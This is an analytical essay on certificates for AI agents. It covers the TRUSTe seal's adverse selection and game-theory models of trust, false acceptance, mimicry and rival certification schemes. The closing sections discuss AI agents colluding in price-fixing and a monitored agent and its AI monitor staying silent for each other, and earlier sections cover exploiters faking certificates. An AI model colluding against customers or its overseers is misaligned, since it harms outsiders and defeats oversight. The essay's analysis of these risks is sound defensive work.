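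The most important comparison is with a market without certificates. Suppose a model is restrained in 40 per cent of its deals there. Once half of the buyers have certificates, it is restrained in 60 per cent of its deals with holders and 20 per cent of those with everyone else. The certificates have produced a large gap between the two groups, but the model is still restrained in 40 per cent of its deals overall.

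## The TRUSTe privacy seal and the problem of who buys certificates

Even if agents respond sensibly to certificates, a certificate is informative only if restrained agents are more likely to hold it than unrestrained ones. Issuers began selling certificates of good conduct to websites in the late 1990s, and dishonest sites were eager to buy them.

### What the seal promised

TRUSTe started in 1997 as a non-profit that awarded privacy seals to websites. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, explains that the companies behind it preferred private certification to new rules from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC endorsed this approach in 1999.

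TRUSTe originally planned three icons to show whether a site's privacy policy was good, acceptable or bad. *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (Connolly, 2008) reports that TRUSTe switched to a single seal partly because no site wanted to display the bad icon. The seal meant that a site had a privacy policy and that, as far as TRUSTe knew, the site had followed it. A site could promise its users very little and still qualify. TRUSTe later added requirements, but some, such as letting people unsubscribe from emails, only repeated existing law.

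Websites paid TRUSTe for its seal. By 2008 it had about 2,400 members, each paying between $500 and $25,000 a year depending on revenue. Edelman, in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, points out that an issuer paid this way earns nothing when it rejects an applicant. If 1,000 sites each offer $1,000 and the issuer turns away the worst 50, it gives up $50,000 in fees, plus whatever it spent finding them.

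TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' descriptions of their own practices and on complaints from users. Edelman counted 3,416 complaints since January 2003, none of which led TRUSTe to require a change at any site. In 2004, for example, users complained about spam from Gratis Internet, which offered free iPods, and TRUSTe found nothing wrong. A lawsuit by New York's attorney general later revealed that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million people despite promising not to. TRUSTe had ended Gratis's membership by then, but Connolly could find no other major company expelled in more than 11 years. In 2006 AOL published three months of searches by 650,000 users, some of whom were identifiable. TRUSTe took no action, and the next year it named AOL one of the three most trusted companies for privacy.

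TRUSTe said its goal was to fix problems, not to expel websites. When customers of batteries.com received spam because of a leak, TRUSTe made the company train its staff and apologise. This may have been better for those customers than revoking the seal. But if sites keep their seals after breaking the rules, visitors can't use the seal to tell them apart from sites that have followed the rules.

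### How certified sites behaved

Edelman tested whether the seal was a sign of trustworthiness by comparing about half a million of the web's most popular sites. He took his measure of trustworthiness from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software entered a different email address into each sign-up form and counted the messages each address received. It also installed the sites' programs on virtual computers, scanned for spyware, and checked the sites for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites.

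Edelman made the same comparison for the privacy seal of BBBOnline, a service of the Better Business Bureau (BBB), which handles consumer complaints about businesses.

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnline privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

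In Edelman's sample, a site with the TRUSTe seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. Most certified sites were still trustworthy, but a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal. Edelman shows that a certificate is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. About 1.7 in every 1,000 trustworthy sites in the sample had the seal, compared with 3.8 in every 1,000 untrustworthy sites.

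Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, and TRUSTe's members still did worse. He wanted to check whether certified sites did worse because they tend to be more complex and so have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe also measured different things. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, as long as its privacy policy allowed this. Edelman argues that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good business practice, so SiteAdvisor's tests were closer to what they cared about. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and discloses this in the paper. TRUSTe disputed the method when Edelman first published the results, and said that an accreditation programme like its own would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy". It added that two of the four worst examples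 had left the programme and that a third was on its public list because of a database error. That error would also have misled visitors who checked the list.

BBBOnline's requirements were stricter, but the evidence that its members were better than other sites is weak. Applicants had to belong to a local BBB chapter, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen rules on privacy. Three of the 287 members failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with about seven expected if they had been no better than other sites. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. Edelman writes that BBBOnline's members also did slightly better among sites with forms or downloads, but the paper's table gives a negative estimate for them, which isn't statistically significant either.

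Strictness also made BBBOnline slow. It had a backlog of applications and had issued only 631 privacy certificates when Edelman checked. The BBB closed the scheme in July 2008, the same month that TRUSTe became a for-profit company. The BBB also offered a seal for general reliability, which had about 50,000 members. It examined those members less closely, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy.

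### Missed reviews and narrow certificates

TRUSTe told consumers that it reviewed every certified company each year. In November 2014, the FTC alleged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and January 2013. *True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc., Doing Business as TRUSTe, Inc* (2014), the FTC's explanation of its settlement with TRUSTe, instead refers to almost 1,000 companies between June 1997 and January 2013. TRUSTe responded that the missed reviews were less than 10 per cent of the total, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn.

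TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case, or less than $200 for each missed review. The FTC (2015) also prohibited it from misrepresenting how or how often it reviews companies. MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC* quotes the agency as saying the payment reflected "a significant portion" of what clients had paid for the missing reviews. Such a penalty does little to deter an issuer, because it mostly returns money for work the issuer never did. Two years later TRUSTe settled a separate case with New York's attorney general. The law firm Hunton reports the allegation that TRUSTe had failed to scan the children's pages of "most or all" of 32 customers for tracking software.

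Connolly, Greenleaf and Waters (2014), in *Privacy Self-Regulation in Crisis*, add conflicts of interest and exclusions in the fine print to the list of problems. A submission from an advocacy group, whose international committee Connolly chaired, gives examples of both. The Australian Privacy Foundation's *Submission opposing the 2014 renewal of recognition of TRUSTe* (2014) examined the first five companies that TRUSTe had certified under a privacy scheme for Asia-Pacific countries:

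- Four of the certificates left out important services. IBM's covered information collected through its website but not through its mobile apps, downloadable software or online software services.
- Two of the five companies had the same largest investor as TRUSTe, and one of them also shared a director with it. Both companies' privacy policies called TRUSTe independent.

Certificates for AI agents could have the same gaps, so a relying party would need to check what a certificate covers as well as who signed it.

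Digital signatures would solve one of the problems with website seals, which were images that anyone could copy. Galexia, Connolly's consultancy, found 73 organisations that claimed to belong to a seal scheme when they didn't, or when the scheme had closed. A signed certificate with an expiry date would have exposed these claims, but not Gratis, whose seal was genuine.

### Why dishonest agents value certificates more

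Economists use the term adverse selection for situations in which an offer attracts the people it suits least. People who expect to live a long time, for instance, are more likely to buy an annuity, which pays an income for life. A certificate that is easy to get has this problem, as the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from earlier show:

1. Suppose relying parties are restrained toward any agent with a certificate and unrestrained toward the rest. A restrained agent earns 3 per deal with a certificate and 1 without. An exploiter earns 5 with a certificate and 1 without.
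2. The certificate is therefore worth 2 per deal to the restrained agent and 4 to the exploiter.
3. If the issuer doesn't check conduct, both can get the certificate for the same fee. At a fee equal to 1 per deal, both buy it. At a fee equal to 3, only the exploiter does.
4. Some restrained agents have less to gain because their counterparts already trust them from earlier deals. They may not bother with the certificate even when it is cheap, so exploiters make up a larger share of those who hold it.

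Raising the fee makes this worse unless the money pays for better checks. Restrained agents drop out first, and the issuer's remaining customers are the ones who profit most from misplaced trust.

In theory, relying parties should learn to ignore a worthless certificate, and the issuer should go out of business because nobody will pay for it. Edelman suggests that TRUSTe survived because some users may never learn and others may learn slowly, judging a seal by the sites that held it in the past. TRUSTe's earliest members included respected companies, whose good conduct would have made the seal more valuable to the dishonest sites that joined later.

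Edelman used old membership lists to test the second explanation. None of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8 per cent of members in January 2000 and 3.4 per cent in January 2006. These figures cover all members, not just the popular sites in the main comparison. The trend fits the explanation, but Edelman had to judge past members by their later behaviour. Dishonest sites that had since closed or reformed would not be counted as untrustworthy, so the early membership may look better than it was.

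TRUSTe also survived the scandals. Now called TrustArc, it was still certifying companies under the Asia-Pacific scheme when it applied to renew its role there (TrustArc, 2024).

Relying parties that use software might learn faster than people browsing the web, because they could record how each issuer's customers behave and share the results. But an agent with a fixed list of approved issuers would keep trusting a bad one until someone changed the list. A language model that decides for itself might not do better, since some models changed their behaviour in response to similarity scores based on coin tosses.

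Edelman proposes changing the issuer's incentives instead. Regulators could publish complaints about certified sites, as the US government does for airlines, or make issuers liable for negligent certification. In the example with a $1,000 fee, an issuer would have a financial reason to reject a bad applicant if it expected accepting it to lead to more than $1,000 in damages. TRUSTe faced little risk of such liability because its terms and conditions prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

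### When the right agents apply

Certification works better if good applicants can meet the standard more cheaply than bad ones. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models this for AI agents that operate a user's account on a platform, as Perplexity's agent does on Amazon. Under its proposal, a platform could refuse agents that failed a safety standard, but it could not refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent met the standard and had the user's permission. The standard might require audit logs, limits on how often the agent sends requests, and careful handling of personal data.

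In the model, providers invest in an agent to reduce its risk. With Zhang and Xu's illustrative values, an investment of *i* gives a risk of 0.15/(1 + 2*i*) and costs 0.6*i*²/*θ*, where *θ* is the provider's efficiency. Tightening the standard from a maximum risk of 0.10 to 0.05 raises the investment a provider has to make from 0.25 to 1, which costs 16 times as much.

Suppose certification is worth 0.4 to every provider after fees. Under the stricter standard, a provider with an efficiency of 1 would have to spend 0.6, so it doesn't get certified. A provider with an efficiency of 2 spends 0.3 and does. Under the looser standard, both would spend less than 0.04, so both get certified. Zhang and Xu prove more generally that if the net gain from certification rises with efficiency, providers above some efficiency cutoff get certified and those below it don't.

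This sorts providers by their compliance costs rather than by how fairly their agents behave, which is the problem Otsuka and colleagues warned about. With the payoffs above, a standard would keep out exploiters and admit restrained agents only if complying cost exploiters more than 4 per deal and restrained agents less than 2.

Some requirements could be easier for honest sellers to meet than for dishonest ones. An auditor might compare the lowest prices that a seller's agent claims it can accept with the prices it accepts in other deals. An honest seller would only have to keep records, while a dishonest one would have to stop lying or risk losing the certificate. BBBOnline's requirement of a satisfactory complaints record worked similarly, because firms that treated their customers well could easily meet it.

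Zhang and Xu warn that certification can become a barrier to entry if the standard is unnecessarily costly, opaque or discriminatory, or if a platform controls it without outside review. Amazon, for example, would have a reason to set a standard that its own shopping assistant could meet and Perplexity's could not. Zhang and Xu recommend publishing the standards, providing a right of appeal and requiring platforms to give evidence when they refuse an agent.

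Errors in testing make it harder to choose the right standard. If an issuer can measure risk only roughly and wants to be confident that an agent is safe, it has to demand a lower risk than its official limit. This rejects more unsafe agents but also more that deserve to pass. Zhang and Xu therefore want issuers to keep monitoring agents after certifying them and to let rejected ones apply again.

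### Partial information about AI systems

People choosing an AI agent often have little information about its safety. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents, found agent-specific safety documents for only four. Certificates could help fill this gap, even if they covered only some of what people need to know.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how much partial information helps. The researchers gave 330 participants 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or a skin image showed cancer. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time, and bad ones, which the researchers called lemons, only 15 per cent. But a third of the lemons had a high accuracy score, as if they had done well on a benchmark and then failed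 in practice.

The researchers varied the number of lemons and whether participants could see the scores. The table shows how informative a high score should have been and how much seeing the scores improved participants' results.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a high-scoring system is good | Extra correct answers per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 67% | 0.8 |
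| 9 | 25% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

The scores didn't make participants delegate more often, but they helped those who did delegate avoid lemons. The same score was much less informative when lemons were common, although the test behind it hadn't changed. A certificate for agents would have the same weakness, so a relying party needs to know roughly how common unrestrained agents are, as well as how often they pass the issuer's test.

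Another group faced nine lemons and one good system, with enough information to identify the good one every time. They delegated only 57.7 per cent of their decisions, although Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right only about 55 per cent of the time alone. Even a fully reliable certificate may therefore bring honest agents less business than it should, at least while people choose the agents.

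The experiment leaves out adverse selection, because the researchers decided how many lemons had high scores. In a real market, the sellers of lemons would try to get high scores too. Suppose, with six lemons, four had high scores instead of two. Only half of the high-scoring systems would then be good, and a participant who picked one of them at random would get the right answer 52.5 per cent of the time. That is slightly worse than the 55 per cent expected of people who ignored the AI systems.

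## When conditional restraint holds and when it divides the market

The value of a certificate to an honest agent depends on how many other agents have one and how often exploiters pass the check. A simple model can combine these two factors, using the payoffs from the earlier sections and other numbers assumed for illustration.

### How common certificates have to be

Suppose agents meet once, in random pairs, and a share *x* of them is certified. A certified agent spends *c* per encounter on its certificate and checks, and is restrained only toward agents it accepts as certified. The other agents are all unrestrained, and a certified agent wrongly accepts one of them with probability *e*, the false acceptance rate. False acceptances include those based on forged or stolen certificates, or on genuine ones that an issuer gave to an exploiter.

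Let *R* be the payoff from mutual restraint, *T* from exploiting a restrained counterpart, *P* from mutual non-restraint and *S* from being exploited. A certified agent earns *R* when it meets another certified agent. When it meets an unrestrained one, it earns *S* if it makes a mistake and *P* otherwise. An unrestrained agent earns *T* from certified agents that wrongly accept it, and *P* from everyone else. Certification therefore pays if

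*x*[(*R* − *P*) − *e*(*T* − *P*)] − (1 − *x*)*e*(*P* − *S*) > *c*.

The first term covers encounters with certified agents, where the agent gains *R* − *P* from certification but gives up the chance to pass the check while unrestrained and exploit its counterpart. The second term is what the agent loses by mistakenly trusting unrestrained agents.

With prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a certification cost of 0.1, certification is worthwhile once the certified share is above (*e* + 0.1)/(2 − 3*e*). In the assurance game, where a fine reduces the payoff from exploitation to 2, the threshold is (*e* + 0.1)/2.

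| False acceptance rate | Share needed in the prisoner's dilemma | Share needed in the assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 21% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 36% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 63% | 25% |
| 0.5 | Out of reach | 30% |

If the check never fails, certification is worthwhile as long as its gains cover its cost. Each meeting with another certified agent is worth an extra 2, so one such meeting in 20 is enough to cover the cost. Programs that read each other's code come close to having a check that never fails.

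Errors quickly raise the required share in the prisoner's dilemma because they both hurt certified agents and reward exploiters. At a false acceptance rate of 0.5, an exploiter averages 3 against certified agents, the same as certified agents earn from each other. Since the exploiter doesn't pay for a certificate, it does better even if everyone else is certified. With a certificate cost of 0.1, certification can be worthwhile only at false acceptance rates below 0.475. A user-agent string that anyone can copy has a rate far above this limit.

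Priklopil (2017) derives a similar condition from a model in which agents can refuse to deal with a suspicious partner. In this model, trusting cooperation is stable if the probability of knowing a partner's type is above a threshold set by the payoffs.

The assurance game has no such limit, because exploiting a restrained agent earns less than mutual restraint does. Even if the check accepted everyone, certification would be worthwhile once 55 per cent of agents had it. The threshold for unconditional restraint in the same game is 50 per cent, and the difference is due to the cost of the certificate.

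In both games the required share is a tipping point. Above it, unrestrained agents gain by becoming certified, so the share grows. Below it, certified agents gain by giving up their certificates, so the share shrinks. In the prisoner's dilemma, a scheme with a false acceptance rate of 0.2 would therefore collapse if it started with 15 per cent of agents and spread if it started with 30 per cent. Even a perfect scheme can't start with one member, because that member would pay 0.1 for its certificate and meet no other certified agents. Chan and colleagues similarly note that agent IDs are useful only if others recognise them, and suggest that creators of such infrastructure build on existing networks. A scheme could also start in a marketplace that admitted only certified agents. Its members would meet only each other and any exploiters that had been falsely accepted, so the rarity of certificates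 elsewhere wouldn't matter.

### Honest agents that fail the check

A check can also reject a genuine certificate. Suppose this happens 10 per cent of the time, and the two sides make mistakes independently. When two certified agents meet, they accept each other 81 per cent of the time and earn 3 each. In 18 per cent of cases, only one rejects the other's certificate and abandons restraint, so it earns 5 and the other earns 0. In the remaining 1 per cent, neither is restrained and each earns 1. Each agent earns 2.89 on average.

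An average loss of 0.11 is small, although it falls on the agents that were wrongly rejected. The share needed rises from 21 to 23 per cent at a false acceptance rate of 0.2, and from 63 to 72 per cent at a rate of 0.4. When half of all agents are certified, an extra percentage point of false acceptance weakens the case for certification about four times as much as an extra point of false rejection. A strict check therefore makes the scheme more stable than a lenient one does, provided its mistakes are spread across honest agents. If it rejects the same agents every time, it shuts them out of the scheme.

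### What keeps mimics out

So far, unrestrained agents lost nothing by trying to pass the check, so all of them tried. Suppose instead that presenting a fake certificate lowers an agent's payoff by 0.3 per encounter and that fakes pass 40 per cent of the time. An exploiter gains 4 whenever a certified agent accepts it, so faking brings in 1.6*x* per encounter on average, where *x* is the share of agents that are certified. Faking therefore raises an exploiter's payoff only when more than about 19 per cent of agents are certified.

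Fakes can stall a certification scheme. Without them, certification is advantageous once the certified share reaches 5 per cent, and the scheme grows. Fakes appear at 19 per cent, and exploiters then do better than certified agents until the certified share passes 25 per cent. The scheme therefore stays at about 19 per cent unless something pushes it past 25 per cent. If faking cost 0.4, certified agents would still earn more than exploiters after fakes appeared, so the scheme would keep growing.

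A penalty for getting caught that deters mimics in a small scheme also deters them in a large one, because more certified agents mean both more opportunities to exploit someone and more chances of being caught. The penalty has to exceed 1 if mimics pass the check 20 per cent of the time, and about 2.7 if they pass 40 per cent of the time. It works only if the mimic has something to lose, such as a deposit or a name it can't easily replace. It would also apply to honest agents that the check wrongly rejects.

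*Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (Fearon, 2013) explains why even a heavy penalty may not eliminate mimics. One example is minors who buy alcohol with fake driving licences. When fakes are common, shops check everyone and minors stop trying. Once fakes become rare, checking isn't worth the trouble, so shops check less and the fakes return. The share of mimics settles where a check costs as much as it is expected to save. In the model, this share is *d*/[*l*(1 − *p*)], where *d* is the cost of a check, *l* is the loss from accepting a mimic and *p* is the chance that a mimic passes a check.

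Suppose a certified agent loses 1 when it trusts an exploiter, and a check costs 0.05 and catches 80 per cent of mimics. About 6 per cent of the agents presenting certificates will then be mimics. A larger payoff from exploitation leads to more checking but does not change this share. For example, if the penalty for getting caught is 4 and faking costs nothing, raising the payoff from 5 to 10 would increase the proportion of certificates that relying parties check from 63 to 87 per cent. Cheaper checks or larger losses for the victims would reduce the share of mimics. These results no longer hold if the penalty is so low that mimicry is profitable even when everyone checks. Fearon assumes that a check never rejects an honest person.

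### Secret handshakes

Biologists and economists studied conditional restraint as a signaling problem long before AI agents existed. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, Robson (1990) imagined a population stuck in a poor outcome, joined by a few newcomers who share a signal he called a secret handshake. Sending the signal does not reduce their payoffs. The newcomers cooperate with anyone who gives it and treat everyone else the way members of the old population treat each other. They do no worse than the old population when they meet its members and better when they meet each other, so they spread.

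In a coordination game, the improvement can last because nobody gains by abandoning the better outcome. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, it is only temporary because a mimic can give the signal and then defect. In Wiseman and Yilankaya's *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (1999), mimics take over, then a new group appears with a different signal, and the population cycles between cooperation and defection. In the working paper, the result was that cooperation would occur half the time on average when new strategies were extremely rare. In the published version, the result is only that it occurs a positive fraction of the time. In their simulations, cooperation could last for long periods, and it generally did better when mutual cooperation had a much higher payoff than mutual defection and exploiting a cooperator gained little more.

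*The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) simulated such a contest with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each of 1,800 agents had a rule for responding to each of 100 signals and could send any of them, which reduced its own payoff by between 0 and 0.5 depending on the signal. More successful agents had more descendants, with occasional mutations. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation survived but defection was more common, and in most encounters one agent exploited the other. A signal that won cooperation spread until exploiters adopted it and it stopped being useful, and then other signals replaced it. In an assurance game, where the payoff was 5 for mutual cooperation and 3 for exploiting a cooperator, nearly everyone cooperated and the population settled on signals that reduced the sender's payoff only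 slightly.

In these simulations, a signal's cost did not protect it from mimics. Abolhasani and colleagues found that how common a signal became depended more on its net payoff, including the cooperation it won, than on its cost. A cost keeps mimics out only if it burdens them more than it burdens cooperators, but each signal cost cooperators and exploiters the same, just as the TRUSTe seal cost restrained and unrestrained websites the same.

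*If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) considers a signal of this kind, the blush. A blush can give away a lie, but someone known to blush has a great advantage in situations that require trust. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012), a review of Frank's later book, explains that emotions can act as commitments, since guilt can stop people from cheating even when cold calculation favors it. A blush is good evidence of such a commitment because people can't easily control it. Nothing an agent writes is equivalent, since an operator can make it write anything. Remote attestation is harder to fake, but it reveals an agent's configuration, which is less closely tied to conduct than a blush is to guilt.

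Unlike a secret handshake, an agent certificate is no use to a mimic that has only seen it. The mimic has to steal the private key, deceive the issuer or change the agent after certification. Issuers and relying parties can make each of these harder.

### Repeated dealings, reputation and liability

The model leaves out everything that happens after an encounter, so it probably understates how robust conditional restraint would be in many markets. If each pair of agents deals three times, as in the earlier example of a provider's agent and a website, an exploiter that passes the check averages 2.33 per deal, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. At a false acceptance rate of 0.4, the certified share needed then falls from 63 per cent to about 15 per cent. Robson similarly concludes that cooperation is ultimately inevitable when the prisoner's dilemma is repeated. Repeated dealing helps only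 if victims notice the exploitation and recognise the agent when it returns.

If victims' reports were accurate, a reputation system would extend this protection to agents that had never met the exploiter. Legal liability would work like the fine in the assurance game. Holding issuers liable, as Edelman proposes, could also reduce false acceptance. These protections are weakest in small one-off deals between agents whose principals are hard to trace, which are also the deals the model fits best.

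### Two schemes that ignore each other

The market could split even if every agent were restrained and every check accurate. Suppose 60 per cent of agents belong to one certification scheme and 40 per cent to another, and each scheme treats the other's members as uncertified. Ignoring the cost of certificates, members of the larger scheme earn 3 in 60 per cent of their encounters and 1 in the rest, an average of 2.2. Members of the smaller one average 1.8. The average across the market is 2.04, but it would be 3 if the schemes recognised each other.

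An agent could get both certificates. The second adds 2 in every encounter with an agent that recognises only the other scheme, so on average it is worth 0.8 per encounter to a member of the larger scheme and 1.2 to a member of the smaller. If it costs less than 0.8 per encounter, members of both schemes have reason to buy it. If it costs between 0.8 and 1.2, only members of the smaller scheme do. Once they all have the larger scheme's certificate, they no longer need their original one, and the smaller scheme may disappear.

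The division lasts if a second certificate costs more than 1.2 or if agents can't get one. At the cost of 0.1 used earlier, almost everyone would buy both, so a lasting division would probably come from refusal or incompatible technology rather than ordinary fees. An issuer might certify only agents built on its own company's models, or a relying party might refuse a competitor's agents whatever certificate they had, as some retailers already do. Chan and colleagues note that different groups could adopt incompatible communication protocols, and warn that organisations could design protocols to benefit themselves financially at others' expense.

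The larger scheme's issuer has a reason to prefer a divided market, even though mutual recognition would benefit its members. While the market is divided, a new agent choosing between the two schemes would earn 0.4 more per encounter in the larger one, which helps that scheme grow. If it became the only scheme, its certificate would be worth 2 per encounter, and the issuer could charge nearly that much. Mutual recognition would let agents choose the cheaper issuer without losing any counterparts.

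Language models might divide a market without any such motive. If they formed groups around certificates, as they did around colour names in experiments by Del Giudice and colleagues, they might ignore a rival certificate that their operator had told them to accept.

### Restrained agents without a certificate

Some restrained agents won't be able to get a certificate from anyone. Their operators may lack the money for an audit, or may run them on home computers that can't produce an attestation. If everyone else is certified, such an agent earns 1 per encounter instead of 3, a net loss of 1.9 after subtracting the 0.1 it saves on the certificate.

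An excluded honest agent earns that 1 only if it also acts without restraint. If it stays restrained toward certified agents while they exploit it, it earns 0 and loses 2.9. Exclusion therefore gives an honest agent a reason to behave like a dishonest one, and that behavior will then seem to justify the exclusion.

In a market that already works fairly well, certification can do more harm than good. In the assurance game, when 80 per cent of agents are restrained toward everybody, those agents earn 2.4 each. Suppose error-free certification is then introduced and restrained agents stop trusting anyone without a certificate. If all restrained agents can get one, they earn 2.5 after paying for it. But if a group making up 5 per cent of the market can't, the excluded agents' earnings fall to 1, while the other restrained agents still earn 2.4. The exploiters' earnings also fall, from 1.8 to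 1, which gives them a stronger reason to reform. Whether that is worth the harm to the excluded agents depends on how many exploiters reform.

### Remedies for division

Mutual recognition restores the full payoff of 3 if both schemes are accurate. If one is inaccurate, exploiters will get certified there and use their certificates under both schemes. Suppose 48 per cent of agents belong to a strict scheme with a false acceptance rate of 0.05, 32 per cent belong to a lax one with a rate of 0.45, and 20 per cent are unrestrained. When the strict scheme recognises the lax one, its members' average payoff rises from 1.85 to 2.41 because they can cooperate with many more agents. But an unrestrained agent now earns 2.44, so the strict scheme's members would do better by giving up restraint. They could welcome recognition at first and later find that it had undermined their scheme. Recognition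 should therefore depend on evidence of each issuer's error rate, and schemes should be able to withdraw it.

An open standard makes such comparisons easier. If the tests and the certificate format are public, several issuers can apply the same tests and any relying party can check the results. An agent might also need only one audit for several certificates, which would make the second one cheaper. But even with a standard, nobody has to accept a competitor's certificate.

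Zhang and Xu's proposed certification rule would create such an obligation for platforms. They argue that a platform free to refuse any agent can wait until the provider has paid to adapt its agent to the platform and then demand a share of the gains. Providers that foresee this invest less. If users can send any agent they like, the provider doesn't bear all the harm its agent may cause, so it invests too little in safety. Their rule falls between these extremes and outperformed both in their simulations, which used assumed values and didn't model any particular dispute. But under the rule, platforms could still exclude honest agents that couldn't get certified.

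Requiring a minimum of restraint toward everyone would help those agents too. A weak rule might let certified agents protect themselves from strangers, for example by insisting on payment in advance, but not exploit them. An uncertified agent that stayed restrained would then earn 1 from them instead of 0. A stronger rule might ban the worst forms of deception in every deal. Suppose this raised the payoff from mutual non-restraint to 2, reduced the payoff from exploitation to 4 and left victims with 1 instead of 0.

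| | Without the minimum | With the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff with two schemes of 60 and 40 per cent | 2.04 | 2.52 |
| Loss of an honest agent that alone can't get certified | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Certified share needed at a false acceptance rate of 0.2 | 21% | 38% |
| Certified share needed at a false acceptance rate of 0.4 | 63% | 83% |

The minimum standard of treatment halves the harm from rival schemes and reduces the harm from exclusion by about as much. It also makes certification harder to sustain, because a certificate is worth less when uncertified agents already get decent treatment. That seems acceptable, since the market depends less on certificates when agents without them are treated tolerably. But a marketplace, court or other body outside the certification schemes would have to enforce the rule on agents that belong to none of them.

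### Cooperation at outsiders' expense

Even a single scheme open to every agent could harm people outside it. Chan and colleagues warned that agents able to cooperate might do so at the expense of outsiders. The model's payoffs don't include effects on these people.

Suppose the two agents in a prisoner's dilemma both sell rice to restaurants. Restraint then means not undercutting each other's prices. Each seller earns 3 if both keep their prices high and 1 if both compete. The extra profit comes from the restaurants, which pay more and buy less. A certificate showing that each seller would keep the agreement would make this cartel more stable, for the same reasons that it makes fair dealing between a buyer and a seller more stable.

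The same problem arises when one AI agent monitors another. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if each agent is tempted to report the other, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation means staying silent. They conclude that it matters how much such agents can learn about one another. An overseer should therefore probably not see a certificate showing that the agent it monitors will return favours, even if that certificate would help the agent's trading partners.

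Restricting what certificates reveal would not be enough in ordinary markets, where buyers and sellers need that information. The commitment itself could be narrowed to cover restraint toward customers and suppliers but not toward competitors, and could require the agent to refuse agreements that raise prices for others. An issuer could test for this refusal by having one seller's agent propose a price-fixing deal to another seller's agent, and could deny a certificate to any agent that accepted.
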